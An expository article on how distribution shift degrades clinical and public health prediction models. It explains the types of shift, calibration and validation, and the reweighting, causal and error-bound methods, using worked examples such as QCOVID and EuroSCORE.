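# Distribution shift and the failure of machine learning models in unstable public health settings

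## What distribution shift is and why public health data are unstable

In February 2021, health officials in England used QCOVID, a calculator that estimates a person's risk of dying from COVID-19, to add 1.5 million people to the national list of patients who should shield at home. In *Risk prediction of covid-19 related death or hospital admission*, Hippisley-Cox, Khunti and colleagues (2023) tested an updated version, QCOVID2, on people who tested positive during the Omicron wave of winter 2021–22. It still ranked the people who died above nearly everyone else, but it substantially overestimated risk.

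The software had no fault, but QCOVID2 had been trained on data from unvaccinated people who tested positive between December 2020 and June 2021. By the following winter, most people in England had received a vaccine, treatment had improved and a milder variant had taken over. Researchers call this distribution shift, or dataset shift, which means a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later used on. It is a major reason a model can do well in its developers' tests and badly in a clinic or a health ministry.

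### What a model learns, and what can change

A prediction model takes some inputs about a person or a place (age, existing illnesses, last week's case count) and returns the probability of an outcome. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The training data are a sample from the joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of every combination of the two. There are two ways to split it:

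P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, such as how many people are old or diabetic. P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome for given inputs, which the model is trained to estimate. P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(X|Y) is the mix of inputs among people with the outcome and among people without it. Textbook machine learning assumes that future data come from the same joint distribution of X and Y as the training data. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) state in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* that real practice breaks this assumption. The problem affects both neural networks and the ordinary regression behind QCOVID.

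In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. A team might train a model on elderly patients and then use it in a younger population where the same signs still indicate the same disease. The model can still perform worse because its training data included few young people and it has to extrapolate.

In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. During an outbreak, for example, a disease becomes much more common, but the features of people with the disease, and of people without it, stay the same.

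Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, a 75-year-old with diabetes in January 2021 and another in January 2022 could have identical inputs to QCOVID2, but the second had probably had several doses of vaccine, which the model does not include as an input.

The kind of shift therefore depends partly on the model's inputs. QCOVID4, which Hippisley-Cox's team fitted to data from the Omicron wave, does include vaccine doses and earlier infections. Men with four or more doses had a 92% lower risk of death than unvaccinated men, and an earlier infection was associated with a 49% lower risk. A vaccination campaign causes covariate shift for QCOVID4, because it moves people from one value of X to another, but it causes concept shift for a model that doesn't include vaccination.

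Measurement shift is a change in how someone records the inputs or the outcome, so that the same number no longer means the same thing. Widespread free testing in England stopped after 31 March 2022, so a count of positive tests in April did not mean what it had in March. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* lists smaller changes, such as new cut-off values and tests from a different manufacturer, among the possible causes of poor performance. In terms of P(X,Y), measurement shift appears as one of the other three kinds. It is worth naming separately because the people and the disease may not have changed at all, in which case the data should be repaired first.

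Real shifts are less tidy than these definitions. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, by a group at Johns Hopkins University, drops the requirement that one factor stay fixed while the other changes, and conjectures that shift usually enters a dataset in more than one way at once. The strict definitions are still useful because the formal conditions for a model to carry over to a new setting depend on which factor stays fixed.

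### Ranking people and getting the risk right

QCOVID2 lost one aspect of its performance but kept its discrimination, which is how well a model ranks people with the outcome above people without it. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which clinical papers often call the c-statistic. It is the chance that a random person with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On a similar measure for data with follow-up times, QCOVID2 scored 0.968 for deaths among women and 0.959 among men in a wave that was not used to develop it.

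Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of all the people with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should go on to have the outcome. Statisticians summarise it with a simple regression:

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Perfect calibration on this measure means a = 0 and b = 1.

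The number b is the calibration slope. Predictions are too extreme when b is below 1 and not extreme enough when it is above 1. For example, if a = 0 and b = 0.5, people with a predicted risk of 90% have the outcome 75% of the time, and people with a predicted risk of 10% have it 25% of the time.

The number a is the calibration intercept. Statisticians usually estimate it separately, with b held at 1, so that it measures only whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. A negative value means they are too high. At a = −0.69, the true odds are half the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 33%. A model can have errors in both intercept and slope. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a heart disease model from 18 European and American centres that had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when tested on patients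 in Innsbruck.

A model can lose calibration and keep its discrimination, as measured by AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted cancer risk by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, even though no patient would then seem to need major surgery.

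Label shift has a similar effect. If the outcome becomes more common and P(X|Y) stays fixed, Bayes' rule implies that everyone's odds rise by the same factor, which is the new overall odds divided by the old. Suppose prevalence goes from 10% to 20%. The overall odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. A person to whom the old model assigns a 10% risk now has a 20% risk, and a person assigned 30% now has a risk of about 49%. On the logit scale, everyone's risk rises by the same constant, so the intercept a changes, but the slope b stays at 1 and the ranking stays the same.

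Real models followed over many years often show this pattern. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk was 5.6% in 2001, when 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, but 2.8% of patients died. Its c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

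*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) covers 15 clinical studies of how models perform under change over time. Calibration got worse in all 11 studies that examined it. Discrimination got worse in 3 of 12, and all three used data from a single hospital. The review included only studies that had tested a remedy, and researchers who see no drift have little reason to test one, so 11 out of 11 surely overstates how often calibration worsens. This selection less easily explains why calibration worsened more often than discrimination.

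How much lost calibration matters depends on how people use the predicted risks. If a health service has enough of a drug for a fixed number of patients and gives it to those at highest risk, only the ranking of patients matters. In the Omicron data, the 2.5% of people whom the outdated QCOVID2 ranked highest included 66.6% of those who died, compared with 72.2% for the up-to-date QCOVID4. Both models did much better than the method in use, an official list of high-risk conditions, which picked out a group of the same size that included 20.6% of those who died.

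Overestimating risk matters if the service treats everyone above a set risk. Two British models of heart disease had almost the same AUROC, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At a treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

### What each kind of validation estimates

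Internal validation estimates how well a model would perform on new people from the same population that supplied the training data. Developers hold back part of the data or resample it many times. This guards against overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training sample. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, show how badly overfitting can mislead. Their model of death after injury scored 0.815 when built from all 20,207 patients in a trial. When they built it from small samples and tested it on those same samples, scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

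Developers learn very little about distribution shift from internal validation, because the records they hold back for testing come from the same clinics and months as the training records.

Temporal validation tests the unchanged model on a later period in the same place, and so estimates how well it lasts. In the Netherlands, van Raaij, Zahra and colleagues, in *The influence of the dynamic context of the pandemic*, built a model of death in hospital from COVID-19 patients aged 70 and over in the first wave. Its results in each wave were:

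| Test | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, early 2020 (internal) | 0.80 | not given |
| Second wave, late 2020 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Third wave, late 2021 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Fourth wave, early 2022 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

In the fourth wave, the model's ranking also got worse. The estimate is rough (the 95% confidence interval for AUROC runs from 0.48 to 0.70), but even the top of that range is clearly below the model's earlier performance.

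One likely reason for the contrast with QCOVID2 is the range of people in each study. Age alone separates most of those who die from most of those who don't among adults aged 18 to 100, whatever the variant. A model for hospital patients over 70 has to rank them by finer signs, such as frailty and severity on arrival, and how these relate to the risk of death can change.

Fridgeirsson (2025) also found that discrimination declined in COVID-19 models, falling by about 0.07 between its peak in the winter of 2020–21 and early 2023. For hospital admission, average calibration error was worst at the start of 2020 and small afterwards. These results are an exception to the rule that calibration deteriorates before discrimination.

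External validation tests the unchanged model on data from a place or population not used to build it, to estimate how well the model performs in new settings. Many statisticians count temporal validation as a type of external validation, but separating the two is useful because a model can stay accurate over time where it was built and still perform poorly elsewhere.

A single external validation also tests a model in only one setting, and performance can vary widely between settings. Van Calster, Steyerberg and their co-authors cite a COVID-19 mortality model that other researchers tested in 24 groups of patients across 16 countries. The pooled c-statistic was 0.77, but the plausible range for a new setting was 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, the range was 0.23 to 1.89, from gross overprediction to serious underprediction.

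A model's poor performance in a new country does not prove that distribution shift is the cause. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, a study of four COVID-19 models in low- and middle-income countries, reports average calibration slopes between 0.37 and 0.85. It describes slopes below 1 as a sign of overfitting, a flaw the models would have had before they were used in these countries. Careful internal validation allows researchers to distinguish overfitting from distribution shift.

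These tests rest on the broader idea of external validity, the extent to which a result from one population, place or period holds in another. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, sensibly add workflows to the list. Moving a model from a hospital to a village health worker changes who enters the data and what happens next, even if the patients are the same.

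### Where the instability comes from

Changes over time can be abrupt, gradual or recurring. Staff may notice when a model fails overnight, but Guan and colleagues warn that a slow decline can go unnoticed unless someone monitors for it.

**New variants and immunity** mainly cause concept shift. A variant can arrive suddenly, as Omicron did in December 2021, while immunity builds up and wanes over months. As these change, individual predictors can stop being informative. Earlier QCOVID versions predicted higher risks of death for South Asian and Black groups in England. These differences were gone in QCOVID4, though Hippisley-Cox and colleagues caution that groups may have tested at different rates. A new disease can also make models of other diseases less reliable. One American hospital switched off its sepsis alarm in April 2020, after COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and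 sepsis.

Seasonal illnesses cause a recurring label shift. Influenza, for example, is far more common in winter, and a model can rely too heavily on this seasonal pattern. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza levels in the United States and missed the swine flu pandemic.

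**Behaviour and policy** can change the inputs, the outcome or the link between them. After a celebrity announces a diagnosis, more people with few or no symptoms get tested. This causes a sudden covariate shift among those tested, and the disease probably becomes rarer in that group too. Treatment policy tends to cause concept shift, and to do so slowly. As more people took statins over the years, people of the same age and blood pressure had fewer heart attacks, and older risk models became less accurate. A lockdown can cause concept shift within a week. Models also cause shift when doctors act on their warnings and prevent the outcomes they predicted.

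**Access to care and testing** determines which people and which infections enter the data. Mukundan and colleagues note that a case count depends on both the number of infections and the share that testing detects, and that the two can't be separated using the count alone. For example, 10,000 infections with 40% detected give 4,000 cases, and so do 20,000 with 20% detected. A change in testing is therefore a measurement shift, usually sudden when a government opens or closes a programme and gradual when clinics extend their reach. It can also be mistaken for concept shift. If only very ill people can still get a test, the death rate among people who test positive rises even though the virus hasn't changed.

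Changes to coding and reporting rules produce the purest measurement shift, typically on a fixed date. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, lists several examples. When American insurers moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list of diagnostic codes, the recorded frequency of 1 in 6 diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%.

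New billing codes for sepsis had a larger effect. Recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. A model trained on those records without adjusting for the new codes would have learned that sepsis had become more common and less deadly.

**Migration** is first of all a covariate shift, because it changes the mix of ages, past illnesses and exposures. It can be gradual (people moving to cities), seasonal (farm work) or sudden (flight from a war). Having the right inputs does not guarantee that a model can adjust. The Johns Hopkins group compared people referred to sleep clinics with people from the general population matched on every measured characteristic, and prediction still did not work equally well in the two groups. Records only partly capture why people go to a clinic. The same must be true of why people cross a border, so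 migration is likely to bring some concept shift as well.

**Funding** acts through most of the other sources. It pays for tests, drugs, outreach and data entry clerks, so a single budget decision can cause all four kinds of shift at once. The change is often sudden, as with cuts to foreign aid, but a budget that fails to keep up with need has the same effect slowly. Unlike most of the other sources, funding loss can also make shift harder to detect, because checking a model's predictions requires recorded outcomes. If follow-up visits stop, only the inputs and predictions can be monitored, and a pure concept shift changes neither.

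## Theory: when a prediction rule can carry over to a new setting

No one can guarantee how well a model will perform in a new setting without assuming that something stays the same. *Causality matters in medical imaging* says that learning from the training data is arguably pointless without any assumption about how the new data differ, because performance can be arbitrarily poor. The theory of distribution shift is mostly a list of possible assumptions and what each one allows.

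### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Suppose a model predicts which tuberculosis patients will stop treatment early, and its only input is whether a patient is young or old. It misclassifies 10% of young patients and 20% of old ones. In the training data 80% of patients were young, so the overall error rate was 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12. A health ministry now wants to use the model in a district where only 40% of patients are young.

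If this is purely a covariate shift, patients in each age group have the same chance of stopping treatment in the district as in the training data, so the error rate within each group carries over. The ministry can calculate an expected overall error rate of 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.16 without recording any outcomes in the district.

Importance weighting extends the calculation to any number of inputs. Write p(x) for the share of the training population with inputs x, and q(x) for the share in the new population. Write R(x) for the model's average loss among people with inputs x. (The loss is a penalty for error. If it is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate.) R(x) depends only on the model and on P(Y|X), so covariate shift leaves it unchanged, and

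loss in the new population = Σ q(x) R(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × R(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the training population in which each person has weight q(x)/p(x). In the example, each young patient has weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each old patient has weight 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the weighted error rate is again 0.16. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits the method to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

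Developers can also use the weights when fitting the model, so that it fits best for the kinds of people it will be used on. This matters most when the model is too simple to fit everyone well, and it doesn't improve a model that already has P(Y|X) right for everyone.

The weights make the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can dominate the average. By a standard approximation, the weighted records are as informative as (Σw)² / Σw² equally weighted ones. For 1,000 training records in the 80/20 mix, that is 500. If only 2% of the training patients had been old, each of them would get a weight of 30, and the 1,000 records would be about as informative as 55. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes a common compromise, which is to make the weights less extreme by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. With an exponent of 0.5, a weight of 30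 becomes about 5.5. The estimate is steadier, but it no longer describes the new population exactly.

Everything so far requires overlap, meaning that the training data include people like those in the new population. *Stable Causal Estimation with Optimal Transport* (2026), which uses the same ratio to compare treated and untreated groups, distinguishes two ways overlap can fail. The ratio can be finite but grow without limit, as it might for older and older patients, who are increasingly rare in the training data. It can also be undefined because its denominator, p(x), is zero. Much of the theory assumes that the ratio has an upper limit or that researchers know it exactly, but neither assumption is safe for a camp of newly arrived refugees.

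The undefined case is easy to miss in practice because software will still return a number. If the training data had no old patients, the weighted error rate would be 0.10, the rate among the young, whether the model was wrong about 20% of old patients or all of them.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) constructs both situations from American census data, using models that predict whether a person has a job. When the training data included all ages but had too many people aged 25 or under, reweighting raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data had nobody over 25, accuracy was 66%, and there were no older people to give more weight. Collecting data on all ages raised accuracy to 73%.

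*Certify or Refuse* (2026) also derives a limit on the error rate that any procedure can guarantee in this situation. Suppose 20% of a new population is unlike anyone in the training data, and the health service insists on predictions for at least 90% of people. Then at least 10 of every 90 predictions concern people about whom the training data are uninformative, and all 10 could be wrong. No procedure can therefore certify an error rate below 11%, however large the training sample. The service can avoid this limit by predicting for fewer people and leaving the unfamiliar 20% to a clinician's judgement.

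### Label shift and the prior-odds correction

Weighting by inputs is the wrong tool when the disease itself has become more or less common, because P(Y|X) then changes too. Under label shift P(X|Y) stays fixed and everyone's odds change by the same factor. Bayes' rule, written in odds, shows why:

P(Y=1|x) / P(Y=0|x) = [P(x|Y=1) / P(x|Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the inputs x are among people with the outcome than among people without it. Label shift leaves it alone. The second factor is the prior odds, the odds of the outcome before anyone looks at the inputs. Dividing the equation for the new setting by the equation for the old one cancels the likelihood ratio:

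new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

The correction can be large. For example, a test might have a sensitivity of 0.80 (it detects 80% of people with the disease) and a specificity of 0.90 (it clears 90% of people without it). At a prevalence of 20%, 1,000 people include 200 with the disease, of whom 160 test positive, and 800 without it, of whom 80 test positive. So 160 of 240 positives are true, or 67%. At a prevalence of 2%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the test detects 16 of 20 people with the disease and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. So 16 of 114 positives are true, or 14%.

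A model that returns a risk needs the same adjustment. The prior odds fall from 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 to 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, so the predicted odds should be multiplied by 0.0204/0.25 = 0.082. A predicted risk of 50% means odds of 1, which become 0.082, or a risk of about 7.5%. Without the correction, a clinic that starts treatment at a predicted risk of 50% would treat some people whose risk is only about 7.5%.

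Importance weighting can also be used under label shift, where the weight depends only on the outcome (*Learning under Target Shift*, 2026). In the example, every training record with the disease gets a weight of 0.02/0.20 = 0.1, and every record without it gets 0.98/0.80 = 1.225.

The correction requires the new prevalence, which a clinic can estimate under label shift without using a more accurate test on anyone. If the prevalence is π, the share of positive results is 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π), so a clinic that sees 11.4% positives can solve for π and get 2%. When a disease is rare, though, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the true specificity were 0.89 instead of 0.90, the clinic would see 12.4% positives and estimate a prevalence of 3.4%, which is 70% too high.

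*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between models that predict from causes and models that predict from effects. This distinction helps show when it is reasonable to assume that P(X|Y) stays fixed. A model that diagnoses measles from a rash predicts from an effect. If measles becomes more common but nothing else changes, the rash looks the same, and label shift is a good description. A model that predicts heart attacks from smoking predicts from a cause. If more people smoke, P(Y|X) plausibly stays fixed instead, and covariate shift is the better description.

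Even for diagnosis the assumption often fails, because the mix of people who reach a clinic changes along with the disease. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model built on hospital admissions and used in general practice, where patients are usually at an earlier stage of illness. Patients with the disease then no longer resemble those in the training data. In an outbreak, a campaign that brings in mild cases would have the same effect. The prior-odds correction would adjust for the change in prevalence but not for the change in sensitivity.

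### Measurement shift and the wrong repair

Suppose 10,000 infections in a region lead to 4,000 reported cases and 200 hospital admissions. A model trained on these data learns a rate of 200/4,000 = 0.05 admissions per case. Then the government closes test sites, and the next 10,000 infections lead to only 1,000 reported cases. The model predicts 50 admissions, but there are still 200.

The virus is no more severe than before. The risk of admission per infection is 0.02 throughout, but the model's input is cases, and

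admissions per case = admissions per infection / share of infections detected

The share detected fell from 40% to 10%, so the correct rate rose from 0.05 to 0.20. Someone who knows the new share can correct the input (1,000/0.10 = 10,000 infections) and leave the rest of the rule unchanged. But the planner can't work out that share from the case count alone and needs information from outside the case reports, such as a survey that tests a random sample of households.

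Applying the remedy for one kind of shift to the other can be worse than doing nothing. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured this with a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. They wanted to estimate the model's F1 score on new data without knowing any outcomes. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged users who do cancel with the share of cancellations flagged.) In one scenario they sampled more users who really were less active. In another they imitated a failed link between database tables, which set recorded activity to zero for a random half of the rows. The average errors in the estimated F1 score were:

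| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users were less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The table link failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting treats every user with zero recorded activity as inactive, and inactive users tend to cancel. After the link failed, many users with zero recorded activity were actually active. Optimal transport, as used here, assumes instead that only the recording changed, so it pairs each new record with an old one and keeps the old outcome. Each method does well only when its assumption holds. When users' activity and the recording both changed, assuming no change at all gave the smallest error.

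A clinic whose records stop syncing produces the same false zeros as in the music subscription example. Leest and colleagues propose logging what happens to data on the way into the model (which links failed, which tables are out of date) and then reproducing those faults in old data with known outcomes. This is feasible for a database but harder when the fault is a test site that closed without notice.

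### Splitting a loss of performance into its causes

Suppose the ministry in the first example follows up some patients in the new district and finds that the model is still wrong for 10% of young patients but is now wrong for 30% of old ones. The overall error rate is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.22, whereas the importance-weighted estimate was 0.16. The error rate is 0.10 higher than the 0.12 in training. How much of this increase comes from the older population, and how much from the higher error rate among old patients?

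The method of Cai and colleagues answers this by comparing the two settings on a common mix of people. Call the training distribution P and the new one Q. Their shared distribution S gives each kind of person a share

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

which is large only where both p(x) and q(x) are large. For the young this is 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.267, and for the old 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.15. Rescaled to add up to 1, the shares are 64% and 36%.

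| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Share in training (P) | 80% | 20% |
| Share in use (Q) | 40% | 60% |
| Share in the shared distribution (S) | 64% | 36% |
| Error rate in training | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Error rate in use | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Write R_P and R_Q for the error rates in training and in use, and E_S[R_P] for the average of R_P over the mix S. The total rise, E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P], is then the sum of three terms:

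- **X shift from P to S:** E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] = 0.136 − 0.120 = 0.016. The new population has more of the difficult people who were already in the training data. Reweighting may be enough.
- **Y|X shift:** E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P] = 0.172 − 0.136 = 0.036. The same kinds of people now have different outcomes. The developers need new outcome data or an input they left out.
- **X shift from S to Q:** E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] = 0.220 − 0.172 = 0.048. The model does badly on people who were rare or absent in training. The developers need data on those people.

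Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the border between the two X terms is somewhat arbitrary. Together they total 0.064, compared with 0.036 for Y|X.

The split between X and Y|X also depends on the mix of patients used to average the change in error. The error rate among old patients rose by 0.10, so the Y|X term would be 0.020 on the training mix and 0.060 on the district's mix, which has more old patients. The shared distribution gives a sensible value between the two, 0.036, without requiring an estimate of how the model would have done on people missing from one of the datasets. But a ministry shouldn't treat 0.036 as a fixed property of the shift, because a different mix would give a different value.

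With dozens of inputs, nobody can tabulate p(x) and q(x). Cai and colleagues instead train a second model to predict whether a record comes from the old data or the new. They use its predictions to set the weights, so a record counts for more when it could easily have come from the other dataset. The method needs outcomes for a sample of the new population, though far fewer than training a new model would require.

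In one test, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, deliberately leaving education out of the inputs. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Their method attributed a substantial part of the drop to Y|X shift. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

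A Y|X shift can appear even when the risk for each kind of person stays the same. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* calls one form of this mixture component shift, in which the data come from several sources that the records don't identify, and the proportion from each source changes. Suppose a disease kills 10% of unvaccinated patients and 2% of vaccinated ones, and a model doesn't include vaccination as an input. If the vaccinated share of patients rises from zero to 80%, the death rate the model should predict falls from 10% to 3.6%, even though neither group's risk has changed.

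The decomposition can also explain why some remedies don't work well. Cai and colleagues examined a technique that trains a neural network on satellite images so that its internal summaries of old and new images look alike. This reduced the loss from X shift, but it doesn't make the outcomes in the two populations alike. The loss from Y|X shift grew, and the network did no better on new images than an ordinary one.

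### Which mechanisms stay the same

A large Y|X term shows that the relationship between X and Y has changed, but researchers need an account of how the data were generated to work out why it changed and whether it will change again in the next district.

The standard example is a model of death from pneumonia that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) analyse it in causal terms in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*. The developers trained the model on hospital patients, and it learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because the hospital tended to send asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. But the model was meant to help decide whom to admit. Patients have not yet had intensive care at that point, so rating those with asthma as low risk could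 lead doctors to send them home.

Internal validation would not have caught this, because the link from asthma to intensive care differs between the data and the intended use. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that, had the data recorded who went to intensive care, the developers could have estimated the risk of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care. This risk doesn't depend on the admission policy. For triage, they could have calculated it with intensive care set to "no".

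This raises the overlap problem again. If nearly every asthma patient in the data went to intensive care, hardly any records show what happened to those who didn't.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a general method for such reasoning, based on a selection diagram. They start with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. They then add a square node, called a selection variable, pointing to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving out a square is a claim that the variable's mechanism is the same in both. If every variable has a square, no mechanism is assumed to be shared, and nothing learned in one population carries over to the other.

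Their main example concerns the effect of a treatment, which they write P(y|do(x)): the chance of outcome y if everyone receives treatment x, whatever they would have chosen. Researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want the effect in New York, where people are older. If the only square points to age, the answer is

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) × P*(z)

where z is age and the star marks New York. This is importance weighting again. Say the treatment raises recovery by 10 percentage points in the young and 30 in the old. With 80% young people in Los Angeles the average effect is 14 points, and with 40% in New York it is 22.

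Now suppose the trial recorded skill in a language instead of age. Language skill has no effect on recovery, but older people have more of it, so the trial data might show the same effects of 10 and 30 points for people with low and high skill. New York has more people with high skill. If that is because New Yorkers learn languages earlier, and they are no older, the effect is still 14 points and reweighting by skill would wrongly give 22. If it is because New Yorkers are older, the effect is different. The recorded data can be identical in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability, their term for whether a result can carry over, is "a causal, not statistical notion".

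Many inputs to public health models resemble language skill more than age. The number of clinic visits, a drug prescription or a missed appointment can stand in for something nobody measured. If one district has more clinic visits than another, its people might be sicker or have a shorter bus ride to the clinic, and the right adjustment depends on the reason.

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, apply selection diagrams to prediction. In their example, a model diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, which aspirin relieves. Smoking, which the data don't record, causes lung cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are at risk of heart disease. A model with both inputs will use aspirin as a sign of smoking, which fails at hospitals where doctors prescribe aspirin differently.

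The obvious fix is to drop aspirin and keep chest pain, but that fails too. Aspirin masks pain, so what an absence of pain means depends on how many patients take aspirin and who they are. In this diagram no set of inputs gives a stable prediction except the empty set, which assigns everyone the same risk. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria recover something better by calculating what the risk would be if aspirin use came from outside the system:

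P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

This calculation uses the fact that aspirin relieves pain but ignores aspirin use as a sign that a person probably smokes. It requires a correct diagram, and it is impossible for some diagrams with unrecorded variables.

Making a model stable, even when that is possible, means discarding useful information. The hint about smoking, for example, will improve predictions in a hospital with similar prescribing habits. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) found this trade-off in both simulated and real data. Stable models limit the damage in the worst case, but unstable ones can do better on average. The choice depends on how large a shift the users fear. A model for one well-run hospital can reasonably use all the available information, but I would not extend that to a model that will be used in different countries.

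The causal approach depends on someone drawing the diagram, and this is its weak point. Butler and colleagues, who favour the approach, concede that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that some sources of shift, such as changes in professional norms or in how an institution allocates resources, may be hard to describe formally. Pearl and Bareinboim had already argued that everyone who applies a result in a new setting makes assumptions like those in the diagram anyway, but that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Their argument seems right, and it is a good reason to draw the diagram even when nobody fully believes it.

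### Error bounds

Another line of theory concerns upper limits on the error in a new setting, made up of the error in training plus some measure of the shift.

Older bounds measured concept shift by comparing P(Y|X) in the two settings at the same x and averaging the difference. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that this measure is unreliable when the two settings don't overlap in x. For example, if the training data include no old patients, they provide no P(Y|X) for old patients to use in the comparison, so the average could take any value.

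Their solution is to compare each person in the new population with a similar person in the training population. They choose the pairs by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one population into the other when the cost of each move is the distance between the two people's inputs. (They add a small technical term to make the pairing unique.) The bound is

error in use ≤ error in training + A × (covariate shift) + B × (concept shift)

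Covariate shift is the total cost of the pairing, and concept shift is the average difference in outcomes between the two members of a pair. A measures how much a small change in inputs can change the model's predictions and hence its loss. B measures how much a small change in outcomes can change the loss.

Suppose the average absolute error in training is 0.12, and the predicted risk changes by at most 0.01 per year of age. Suppose also that each person in the new population is 12 years older than the person they are paired with in training, and that the actual risks of paired people differ by 0.05 on average. For absolute error, B is 1, so the average error in the new population is at most 0.12 + 0.01 × 12 + 0.05 = 0.29. It could be well below 0.29, even below 0.12.

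Chen and Xia tested the bound on data from a public competition to predict enzyme stability. They trained on 60 enzyme families and tested on 120 others, and the bound was generally just above the actual error. Concept shift caused most of the difficulty, which helps explain why thousands of competitors had struggled. On a harder task, recognising objects across photographs and drawings, the bound was looser but still rose and fell with the error.

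The bound has two drawbacks as a planning tool for a health ministry. First, paired people are similar but not identical, so part of the "concept shift" can come from, for example, the age difference between a 50-year-old and a 62-year-old, even when P(Y|X) hasn't changed. Second, estimating the concept term requires outcomes from the new setting. A ministry that has those outcomes can measure the model's error directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

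### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

For some shifts, a ministry needs to collect outcomes no matter how closely it watches the inputs. Suppose patients in two districts have exactly the same mix of ages, symptoms and test results, but the disease is as deadly as it was in the training data in one district, while a drug-resistant strain has doubled the death rate in the other. Any method that uses only the training data and the new inputs has the same information in both districts, so it must give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one.

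*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this with a monitoring system for automated risk decisions. When the researchers changed P(Y|X) but not the inputs, none of the system's warning measures changed. Monitoring inputs is still worthwhile because many concept shifts come with input changes that can raise an alarm, but the alarm doesn't measure how much performance has dropped. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats estimating this drop from unlabelled data as infeasible without further assumptions.

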